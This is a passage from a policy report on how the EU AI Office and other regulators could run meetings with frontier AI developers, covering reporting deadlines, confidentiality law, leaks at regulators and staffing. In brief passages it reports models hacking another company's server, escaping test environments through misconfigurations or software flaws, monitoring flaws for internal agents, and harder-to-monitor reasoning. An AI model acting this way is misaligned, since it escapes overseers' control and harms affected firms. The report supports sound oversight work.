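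In the EU, the report that a signatory submits at release must describe how it has used the model internally, including to develop or evaluate other models. By then, the company may have been using the model for months. The duty can sometimes begin earlier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is for processes essential to a product or service for others. A developer that runs an unreleased model behind a paid service might therefore already have to submit the report. A model used only to help with research probably falls outside this rule, and lawyers dispute how far the Act covers unreleased models at all. The AI Office is therefore likely to learn about internal research use first from a meeting, though officials would still need a way to verify what they hear.

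### Release and later changes

A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the company intends it to behave. It outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

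The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, with the justification and any information about major changes in the risk landscape. The office may therefore receive the test results three weeks after the public receives the model. A meeting some weeks before the planned release would let officials raise doubts while the company can still easily act on them.

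Officials can use that meeting to ask about choices that a written report presents as mere method. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code names the steps at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. One example comes from OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. Counting refusals this way makes the test less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to report one the model lacks.

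The same document reported that OpenAI had found it harder to monitor the model's reasoning. The company released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment, the degree to which it behaves as its developer intends. An official could ask how much worse the monitoring would have had to get for OpenAI to postpone the release, and whether anyone involved had argued for waiting.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such judgement calls, and that every developer explain its choices at each step. Her proposal appears in an opinion piece, and companies would soon learn to prepare smooth answers to a fixed list. The list would still let officials put the same questions to every company, which matters when they otherwise hear each company's account separately.

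Officials can leave much of the technical detail in the company's files. According to the European Commission, providers must keep documentation on a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, but have to give it to the AI Office only on request. Officials do not need a copy of the exact architecture unless they have a question that depends on it, and if the office never receives the details, they cannot leak them.

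After release, meetings can cover the conditions that the company named in its report. The company must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, such as more training, access to new tools, a new kind of use, an incident, or a better test that casts doubt on earlier results. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before it makes the change available on the market. In other cases the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time", so officials and the company could use a meeting to agree on a date. The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days of its completion.

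For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one. The company must also review its Framework at least every 12 months. Between these updates and reviews, an official mainly needs to know which safeguards users have bypassed and whether the pattern of misuse is changing. The company can describe both without naming its customers.

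### Incidents

Incident rules have the shortest deadlines. The EU limits depend on the type of harm, while the American ones depend mainly on urgency.

| Rule | Event | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
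| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

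In the EU, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be some time after the event. Suspecting that the model was reasonably likely to have been involved is enough, so the company cannot wait for proof. California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police, and its 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services.

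The first EU report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved, and what the company has done or recommends that authorities do. The analysis of causes can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report within 60 days. It keeps the records for at least five years. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make lawyers less inclined to delay reporting.

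A call soon after the first report of an incident would let officials ask whether the danger continues and whether the same failure could happen at another company. The person who led the response should answer, since a prepared statement will rarely cover what the investigators still do not understand. Officials need a detailed account of events, including which safeguards failed. If the model broke into another firm's computers, they don't need the business data it found there.

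### How a meeting could run

The European Commission's account of its dialogues gives no frequency, agenda or list of participants. Banking has a better-documented procedure, but it is only an analogy and does not show what works with AI developers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks and insurers. Under the July 2023 version of its published approach to banks, supervisors normally hold an internal stocktake of each bank once a year, and less often for some smaller ones. They discuss the main risks the bank faces, and colleagues who do not supervise it day to day challenge their conclusions. The PRA then writes to the bank's board about the few risks that concern it most and the action it expects. During the rest of the year, supervisors study the bank's data and meet its executives and directors, most intensively at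 banks whose failure would cause the most damage.

An AI regulator could copy the letter and the stocktake. To write the letter, officials have to choose a few priorities, and they send these directly to the board so that managers cannot filter the message. Holding the stocktake without the company present lets officials compare their impressions before the company has a chance to reply. The yearly cycle would suit AI less well, because a developer can plan, train and release a model within twelve months. A bank's business usually changes more slowly, and supervisors can see much of the change in its regular data returns.

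A regulator could therefore send one letter a year, hold a meeting every quarter and call an extra meeting after any of four events: a test result well above the prediction, a new privileged task for an internal model, a release date moved earlier or a serious incident. A half-hour call might be enough for an extra meeting. The intervals in the following procedure are illustrative and untested.

Ten working days before a regular meeting, the official sends an agenda. It always covers changes in training plans, internal use, safety staff and the predicted dates for reaching the next risk level, as well as any questions the company has yet to answer. The company adds its own items and sends documents five working days before the meeting. Where possible, it should send papers that its staff wrote for their own use, because these are less likely than a presentation to be written to please the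 regulator. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic gave existing internal material to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and answered its written and spoken questions.

The regulator could send one official to lead, another with technical expertise and a third to take notes. The company sends the people who know the answers, who will differ from stage to stage. Its lawyer may attend, but if the lawyer answers the technical questions, the regulator should ask for another session with the engineers. Once a year, the board member who oversees risk should attend and explain what the board did about the regulator's letter.

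Within five working days of the meeting, the official sends the company a short record of the facts, any disagreement, and each promised answer with a name and a date beside it. The company may correct factual errors but not the official's assessment. Under the Code, the AI Office treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company does not break a promise by changing its plans. The record should give the date of each plan, and the company should agree to report important changes without waiting for the next meeting. If the company misses a deadline for an answer and then a second one, the official can propose a formal request for information.

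### One developer's year

Calder is an invented developer that already sells a model in the EU's most capable category, has signed the Code and had revenue above $500 million last year. In 2027 it meets the AI Office on 12 January, 13 April, 13 July and 12 October, and the next meeting is on 11 January 2028. For its new Model A, Calder plans to run 40,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and Calder expects to achieve 40% of that speed. The formula for estimating compute gives about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both the EU threshold and the higher one in SB 53.

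| Date | Event | Wait until the next regular meeting | What written duties bring sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Calder settles the compute plan for Model A | 85 days | Notification to the Commission by 1 February |
| 20 April | A test during training shows far more hacking ability than predicted | 84 days | No fixed deadline before release |
| 10 May | Staff start using Model A to write code and produce training data for Model B | 64 days | A summary to California by 30 June, if Calder reports at the end of each quarter; nothing in the EU before release |
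| 20 July | Calder learns that Model A broke into another company's server during an internal task | 84 days | First report to the AI Office by 25 July |
| 15 September | Calder releases Model A, two months earlier than it told officials in July | 27 days | Model Report on the day, or an interim report then and the full one by 6 October |
| 20 October | Calder settles the compute plan for Model B and prepares to start training in November | 83 days | Notification to the Commission by 3 November |

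Several of these events fall just after a meeting, so the example is close to the worst case. If events fell at random, the average wait in a quarterly cycle would be about 45 days. Monthly meetings would shorten the average wait to about 15 days, which is still too long for an incident that a company must report within five days.

The written duties cover some of the gaps, so the AI Office hears about both training runs and the break-in long before the next regular meeting. They don't cover the spring, when Calder discovers the hacking ability and starts using the model to build its successor. The April meeting is a week too early to cover this, and by July Model A has been helping to build Model B for nine weeks. California may know about the internal use by then, but the summary goes to a state office, not to Brussels.

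The summer gap is more dangerous, because Calder has an incident and then releases the same model with no regular meeting in between. The AI Office receives the first report by 25 July and an update by 22 August. If Calder resolves the incident on 24 August, its final report, with the full analysis of causes, is due only by 23 October, more than five weeks after the release. Calder could meet every deadline and still release the model before officials know why the model broke into the server. At an extra meeting in late July, officials could have asked for that analysis before the release. They could not have insisted on it in the meeting, but Calder would have had to either agree or refuse openly.

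Calder and the AI Office would meet eight times instead of four if they held extra meetings for the test result, the internal use, the incident and the earlier release date. For ten developers with a similar year, the total would rise from 40 meetings to 80, and officials would have to read documents and follow up on unanswered questions for each one. The extra meetings also depend on Calder admitting that something unexpected has happened. Officials would therefore need Calder's written prediction when training starts, and an agreed margin above which a result counts as a surprise.

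## Protecting commercial secrets and security information

After eight meetings in a year, the AI Office would have a dated record of when Calder trains its models, how much compute it uses, what surprised its engineers and when it plans to sell the models. The same server might hold similar records on nine other developers, and anyone who obtained all ten would know more about the state of the industry than any company in it.

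### What could leak and who would gain

| Information | Who would gain most | What they could do with it | When it loses most of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rival developers, states building up their own AI industry | Copy an improvement without paying for the research | When others discover or publish the method |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | Rival developers | Imitate the design, estimate what the model costs to run | When a newer design replaces it |
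| Compute plans | Rivals, suppliers of chips and power, investors | Estimate the size of the next model, raise prices, trade shares | When the company announces the model |
| Release dates | Rivals, investors | Launch first, trade before the news | On the day of release |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Criminals, foreign states | Get round a model's safeguards or enter the company's systems | When the company repairs them |
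| Model weights | Foreign states, criminals, rivals | Run the model without the developer's control | When equally capable models are freely available |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them and has enough chips can run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker who takes over an outside evaluator's access might steal the weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden weaknesses.

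Officials rarely need the model's weights in a meeting because they cannot learn anything by reading them. They can ask who at the company can copy the weights and how quickly the company would notice a theft. Finding out what the model does requires running it, which is a job for a formal evaluation. For that, the European Commission can demand access to the weights under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. Even then, evaluators may be able to work on the developer's own machines without creating a second copy.

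Officials should also limit what they record about unpatched weaknesses. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several flaws the company had not known about. An official would need to know how serious such a flaw is, whether anyone has exploited it and when the company will repair it. The official would not need instructions for exploiting it, which would be dangerous if the notes were stolen. If other developers probably have the same flaw, the company that found it can give the details directly to their security teams, and the regulator can check that it did.

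The information in the first four rows of the table is harder to withhold from officials, because they need some of it to do their work. They also learn things that aren't in the documents. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a description of a training process, from tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach a problem. An official who spends years listening to engineers will absorb some of both.

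### Confidentiality under EU law

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, so it covered the dialogues held in the year before the Commission could fine anyone. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between the authorities.

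The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect, among other things, trade secrets, source code, national security interests and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

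The article's protection of trade secrets has exceptions, taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, for press freedom and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, among other things. The article itself sets no penalty for an authority that leaks. A developer could sue the Union for damages under the EU treaties, but it would have to prove that an unlawful act by the institution caused its loss. That would be difficult if its only evidence was that a rival had launched a similar product a few months later.

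Officials also have a personal duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The duty covers information about companies, their business relations and their costs, and it continues after officials leave their posts. The implementing regulation extends it to independent experts who evaluate models for the Commission. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, and it can end the appointment if the protection later proves inadequate, although confidential information may already have leaked by then.

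Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a general right to see documents held by EU institutions. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The public's interest in knowing how the regulator does its job counts in favour of disclosure. No such override applies if disclosure would undermine public security. A description of an unrepaired security flaw therefore has firmer protection than a business plan, and a developer cannot be certain that the plan will stay private.

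Government authorities can share a developer's information widely without breaching Article 78. The article does not affect their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. National authorities that receive a developer's data must also keep it confidential, but each additional recipient is another place from which someone could steal it. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. It is doubtful whether this provision covers the UK AI Security Institute, because the institute is not a regulator. The article does not give the developer a say in who receives its information, so a company worried about this should ask who will receive it before handing anything over.

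### When companies claim secrecy or ask for the file

An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators face a strict test of necessity, while a company can obstruct access by claiming trade secrecy with little proof. This criticism applies more to informal meetings than to binding requests under Article 91, because Article 78 gives companies no right to withhold trade secrets from the Commission.

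The implementing regulation removes part of the imbalance. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version with the secrets blacked out. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also decide to disclose a real secret because of an overriding interest. The company then has one week to object, after which the Commission can disclose only through a reasoned decision that gives at least one more week's notice.

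The same proceedings can expose one developer's secrets to another developer's advisers, because a company accused of breaking the rules has a right to see the evidence. Suppose the Commission accuses developer A, and its file contains some of developer B's security papers because officials used B's practices for comparison. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, A can ask for access to the file. A itself receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets redacted.

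Normally, a small group of A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions. The Commission must know their names in advance, and none of them may be an employee of A. They may not tell A what they read or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. The Commission can require them to read the file on its premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document from them if the likely harm to B outweighs the document's importance for A's defence.

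B has limited control over this. The regulation provides that anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for such proceedings agrees that others may gain access to them under these rules. It doesn't specify what happens to papers that B showed officials in a routine meeting a year earlier, before any case existed. If officials later add those papers to the file, A's advisers could probably read them. The AI Office's internal documents are outside the right of access, which is a reason to keep officials' assessments separate from the papers a company supplied. Officials should also tell developers at the first meeting what could happen to their documents if a case begins, because developers may otherwise take "confidential" to mean nobody outside the office will ever read them.

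### Confidentiality under US law

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose trade secrets or similar business information learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official also loses their job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that an injured company cannot sue under the Act. The company can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release documents. State officials, including those who receive developers' reports in California, are subject to state law instead.

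Anyone can request documents from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. An agency that wants frank meetings with developers can therefore strengthen the protection of what they share by giving that assurance in writing beforehand. The exemption does not entitle the agency to withhold information from Congress.

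A developer might also claim compensation if the government published its secrets. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

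Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law expressly guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. The Court found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when Monsanto had no such guarantee, and held that the Trade Secrets Act did not provide one. It also found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew the new conditions when it submitted the data. Where a taking did occur, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the programme.

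If the Court's reasoning carries over to AI, Congress could allow a regulator to publish certain safety findings, provided the law made this clear before developers submitted their information. A blanket promise of secrecy would be harder to withdraw later. The Court's reasoning rested more on the promise of secrecy than on the value of the data, which weakens the argument that AI developers should be treated differently because their secrets are worth far more than pesticide data.

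### Break-ins at three regulators

Legal duties restrain officials and lawyers, but they do little against an intruder in another country. In the three best-documented cases, none of which concerns AI, outsiders broke into regulators that held information companies had good reason to keep private.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file their reports. Companies can send test files in advance to check that the system will accept the real ones, and some had put actual, unpublished results into these tests. In 2016 a hacker copied such files. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used the results to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, and made at least $4.1 million.

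According to a statement quoted in *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* (Kimpel, 2017), the SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and promptly repaired the flaw, but learned only in August 2017 that traders might have profited from the intrusion. The SEC's chairman, Clayton, wrote in his *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (2019) that he was informed of it that same month, shortly after his arrival. He ordered security reviews and, as Mondaq reports, authorised the hiring of more staff and outside technical help. Better detection would have reduced the damage, as would a rule against using real figures in test files. Invented figures would presumably have tested the system just as well.

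The European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a breach in December 2020, while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. According to EMA, the hackers got into one IT application and mainly sought data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed that the hackers had reached documents from their vaccine applications, as Mezher (2021) reported in *Cyberattack*. The agency has not said how long the hackers had access, but a Dutch newspaper, relayed by Engadget, cited unnamed sources who put it at more than a month.

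In January 2021 some of the material that hackers had taken from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) appeared online, including confidential emails about the evaluation of vaccines. EMA found that individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had manipulated some of the material by combining messages from different people and adding titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Partly quoted emails between an AI regulator and a developer could similarly make a dangerous model look safe, or make a careful regulator look as though it were hiding something.

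EMA had to search the stolen documents one by one for trade secrets and personal data before it could tell each company what it had lost. It held its closing meeting with the affected companies on 7 May 2021, about five months after it disclosed the attack. *Update on cyberattack* (Nolte, 2021), a presentation to the industry, reports stronger defences and a review of the agency's security strategy but does not describe the new measures.

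The third case is the closest to bilateral monitoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises large US banks, partly through confidential exchanges with each one. Intruders had access to about 100 of its email accounts for more than a year before the OCC discovered them on 12 February 2025, according to SecurityWeek. S&P Global dates the start of the breach to May 2023 and adds that Microsoft alerted the OCC. Finextra dates the start to June 2023 and reports that the hackers probably reached more than 150,000 emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

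After the OCC was hacked, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic information sharing with it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). The OCC later raised the standing of its technology and security department in a reorganisation, as Brandt describes in *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security*.

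Those banks' supervisor had strong legal powers over them, but a developer in a voluntary dialogue could cut back much further. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal under which governments would approve advanced AI models before release, recommends strong information and personnel security at the regulator, partly to protect the regulator's access. The OCC case supports that reasoning. Yet the Commission has said little in public about its own defences. When asked in May 2026 how it would secure any access to frontier models, its spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder.

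### Controls on documents and devices

Many industries already let outsiders see secrets under supervision, and Charnock and colleagues draw on those industries' methods for assessors who work inside AI companies. A regulator could use most of the same methods for documents it discusses in meetings. There is still little evidence that they suit AI developers, so the following order of controls rests mainly on reasoning and on practice in other industries.

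The first safeguard is to ask for less information, which protects against both thieves and careless officials. When Calder's test reveals unexpected hacking ability, officials need the score, the earlier prediction and a description of the tasks, but not transcripts of working attacks. However, a company can easily make a short summary look better than the full results would. If the score looks suspicious, officials must be able to see the underlying material, though they can do so without keeping a copy. Asking for less also fails when a company sends too much unprompted, as happened with the EDGAR test files, so a regulator should return or delete anything it did not ask for.

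Labelling documents helps honest people avoid mistakes. A label can list the owner, the type of secret, who may read the document and when it should be deleted. An official about to email Calder's compute plan to another company might then notice the mistake. Labels also help the regulator answer public access requests faster. They do not protect against thieves, who may use them to find the most valuable files.

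Companies have a reason to mark everything confidential, and officials who see the same warning on every page will stop reading it. In ordinary meetings, the regulator could follow the implementing regulation and ask companies for a reason for each confidentiality claim and a version of the material that it can share. Two labels, one for commercial secrets and one for security information, would probably be enough. Officials should also apply them to their own meeting notes, because a spoken remark about a release date is as sensitive as a written one.

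Officials can read the most sensitive papers in a reading room without receiving copies. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room inside the bank and have read-only access to relevant systems. In US patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the lawyers' offices and take no copies away. If the OCC's staff had read the banks' most sensitive papers this way, the intruders would not have found them in the mailboxes, though they could still have found emails about them.

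Officials who read a document in a reading room can still remember figures from it, and the regulator is left without evidence if the company later changes or loses the document. To address the second problem, officials can keep a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Even a small change to the file produces a different code, so officials can later check whether the company has produced the same document. A deleted document can't be recovered from the code, so the company should also promise in writing to keep it.

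The developer can also lend officials a laptop that it manages itself. It can encrypt the device, block downloads and erase it remotely if it is lost. This prevents leaks through an official's own infected computer or badly protected account. It also prevents officials from asking a commercial chatbot to summarise Calder's test results, which could send the results to one of Calder's rivals. Someone can still photograph the screen with a phone, which is why visitors to US facilities for highly classified information hand over their personal devices at the door.

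A laptop managed by the developer can also reveal information about the regulator, because the developer may be able to see which pages officials read and for how long. If officials keep returning to one test result, the developer learns what worries them. Officials should therefore write their own assessments on the regulator's equipment. Monitoring ten developers would also mean handling ten laptops, which is easier if each official deals with only one company.

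Access logs record who opened which file and when. They discourage staff from opening files out of curiosity, and after a break-in they help the regulator work out what the intruder saw. After its own breach, the European Medicines Agency was eventually able to say that it had a full overview of the documents accessed. But a log does not block access, and it helps only if somebody checks it. Intruders stayed in mailboxes at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, for more than a year. A log also cannot easily distinguish an official from a thief using that official's password.

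The regulator and the developer may disagree about who should keep the log. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers monitor outside assessors to check that they stay within the agreed scope. The implementing regulation lets the Commission make a provider switch off logs that track the Commission's use of a model when necessary to protect the evaluation. That power concerns model access, so the parties would need their own agreement for documents shared in a routine dialogue. The regulator could keep the log and promise to show the developer the relevant part if a leak is suspected.

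Limits on copying reduce the number of places a document can leak from. The regulator can disable printing and forwarding, and put the reader's name across each page so that a leaked copy can be traced to that reader. Research centres that hold sensitive health data screen material before it leaves, and an AI developer might ask to screen officials' notes in the same way. The developer should not have the final say, because it could then remove criticism along with trade secrets. A second official could decide on any passage the developer disputes. These measures do not prevent someone from retyping a few lines at home.

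Keeping fewer copies also reduces the risk that a court will order their disclosure. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, a US bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Before sending a developer's papers to an outside expert, a regulator should therefore find out whether a court could force the expert to produce them.

Secure destruction limits what a future intruder can find. The hackers who breached the OCC had so much to read partly because email piles up. Article 78 requires deletion once the authority no longer needs the data, but the AI Office could argue that it needs evidence for a long time. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Certain steps, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart this period, up to a normal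 limit of ten years. Keeping every paper for ten years in case the office might want to impose a fine would be legally cautious but bad for security.

A better rule would give each document a deletion date when it arrives. Officials could delete detailed compute plans soon after the model's release, keeping only the total, and preserve papers about a suspected infringement until the case ends. Someone has to check that copies in backups, email attachments and outside experts' computers are deleted too, and then confirm this to the developer. Deleting a document doesn't make officials forget what they read, so the regulator also has to decide who learns which secrets.

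## Assigning each official to one model

Single-model assignment limits each official to one model. It is meant to prevent a leak that reading rooms and access logs cannot stop, in which an official accidentally reveals one developer's secret by asking a rival a question.

An official can also reveal a secret without asking a question. Suppose an official covers both Calder and an invented rival, Morrow, and knows that Calder has cut its costs by generating much of its own training data. When Morrow's engineers say their next training run will take five months, the official could remark that this seems long, which would hint that there is a better way. If the engineers mention Calder's method, the official could confirm that it works by not looking surprised. Leaving out Calder's name helps little, because there are so few leading developers that Morrow can probably guess which one it is.

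Officials can also reveal a secret by asking for something. If they ask Morrow for a safeguard they have seen at Calder, Morrow learns that somebody has made it work. The public benefits when good safeguards spread, so a regulator may want Morrow to know. In that case, the regulator should ask Calder's permission or publish general guidance, so that the disclosure does not depend on one official's remarks.

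*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats developers' fear of leaks to competitors as legitimate and classes a company's methods for developing and evaluating its models as trade secrets. Officials hear about these methods in meetings.

Nobody knows how often such slips happen, because they are easy to miss. The well-documented leaks at regulators were break-ins, which this rule would not have prevented. No AI regulator is known to assign each official to one model, though one could do so without announcing it. The argument for the rule therefore rests on reasoning and comparisons with other industries.

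### One model or one company

Taken literally, the rule would require a new official for every model. Calder uses Model A to produce training data for Model B, so an official who covered only Model B would still need to know a great deal about Model A. The same engineers would answer questions about both. Separating the two officials would not protect any secrets from a rival, and would make it easier for Calder to tell them different things.

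*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should target companies instead of models. It points out that some risks, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider, belong to no particular model. Models are also hard to separate. OpenAI released its o1 model alongside o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding, and a developer may soon use one model to discover the design of the next. The paper discusses whom the law should cover and not staffing, but an official assigned to a single model would face the same difficulties.

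Assigning each official to one model limits what any one of them knows about a large developer, and a newcomer may question habits that colleagues have stopped noticing. A regulator can get most of these benefits by dividing the work within a team instead, with one person following Model A's release and another following Model B's training, while both can still share what they learn.

"Single-model" should mean one developer's line of models, including unreleased models and successors. Each official would handle confidential information about only one developer at a time and keep the assignment when a new model replaces the old one.

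If Morrow builds a product on Calder's model and complains about the model, Morrow's official should pass the complaint to Calder's team instead of raising it with Calder. If Calder buys Morrow, the regulator can merge the two teams only after the purchase is complete, because until then the companies are competitors and the deal may fall through.

### Six developers

Suppose a regulator supervises six developers, and an official leaves to join one of them. If the official covered all six, the new employer gains someone who knows five rivals' secrets. If the official covered only one, the new employer gains at most one rival's secrets. An official who joins the company they covered brings no rival's secrets, but the move creates a conflict of interest that cooling-off rules have to address.

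The table compares these arrangements with a compromise in which each team covers two developers. The staff numbers are assumptions.

| | One shared team | Three teams, two developers each | Six teams, one developer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials needed | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Developers whose secrets each official knows | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Rivals' secrets one official can take to a new employer among the six | 5 | At most 2 | At most 1 |
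| The same figure added up over all officials | 60 | At most 36 | At most 24 |
| Ways one official can reveal one developer's secret to another in a meeting | 30 | 2 | 0 |

Separate teams need twice as many people as the shared team, but they cut the total in the fourth row by 60%. The compromise brings much of this benefit with six extra people, and more of it if the regulator pairs developers that compete little with each other. A regulator that cannot afford 24 officials should consider the compromise before giving up on the rule.

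A team of four would have an official to lead the meetings, a technical expert, a record-keeper and a deputy to cover absences. A shared team can be smaller than six separate teams because the six developers will rarely all be busy at once, and one computer security expert can work on all of them. If an official costs €150,000 a year including overheads, six separate teams of four would cost €3.6 million a year and a shared team of 12 would cost €1.8 million.

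Finding enough experts is probably harder than paying them. Twenty-four people would take up almost two-thirds of the 38 staff the AI Office was gaining in August 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, so an American regulator would need 20 to 40 officials under the same rule.

Separate teams would also be underused in quiet months and short-staffed in a crisis. If each developer has eight meetings a year, as Calder would with its extra meetings, and three officials attend each one, a member of the shared team attends 12 meetings a year and a member of a separate team attends six. The shared team could assign eight people to a serious incident at Calder, while Calder's own team has four, and anyone it borrowed from Morrow's team would then know both companies' secrets.

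The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) saves staff by combining resident generalists with traveling specialists. According to NRC, each operating nuclear power plant has at least two resident inspectors. At the fuel facilities described in its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), NRC expects residents to be generalists, while inspectors from a regional office examine subjects such as radiation control and physical security in depth.

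An AI regulator could copy this with two generalists for each of the six developers and six shared specialists, or 18 people in total. But the specialists would learn the most sensitive technical details of every developer, so this arrangement saves staff by relaxing the rule where it matters most. They could be given a narrow question, such as whether a particular test can detect a particular ability, without seeing the rest of the file. That would help only when the question itself does not reveal the developer's method.

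### Barriers between the teams

Assigning each official to one model has little value if the official assigned to Morrow can open the folder on Calder. The information barrier has to cover shared drives, mailing lists and calendars as well as formal files. A calendar entry such as "Calder, launch moved to September" reveals a release date. The teams also need separate rooms for calls and a rule against discussing a developer's plans with each other over lunch, which software can't enforce.

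The team of four includes a deputy to cover for absent colleagues. If an official must still help another team, a manager should record the official's name, what they saw and when. From then on, the regulator should treat that official as knowing two developers' secrets, even after they return to their old team.

Senior managers cannot be limited to information about one developer. The person who decides whether to send formal requests to both Calder and Morrow has to hear about both, and so do the lawyers who check the requests. They can often decide from a summary of the problem rather than the technical documents, and they should not lead the regular meetings. A few people at the regulator will still know something about every developer, and they would do the most damage if they moved to industry.

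If the regulator told each company which officials may see its information, the company could object to a real conflict of interest, such as an official whose spouse works for a rival. Charnock and colleagues note that in international nuclear safeguards, states must consent to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI regulator should not give developers this veto, because they could use it to reject the officials who ask the hardest questions.

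### What separate teams miss

An official who has seen only one developer cannot tell whether its practices are unusually good or bad. METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, also sent a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use and monitoring to those two companies, Google and Meta. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's comparison showed differences in how thoroughly developers track their internal use of computing power. An official who knew only the least thorough company might have assumed its records were normal.

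Separate teams can also mistake a failure shared by several developers for an isolated one. Charnock and colleagues trace Anthropic's hacking incidents, and a similar one at Meta, to badly configured test environments that gave models access to the internet. OpenAI's models had instead escaped through a flaw in a supporting program. A team that saw all three cases would quickly suspect a problem with how the industry isolates models during tests, while three separate teams might each accept that one company had made a mistake.

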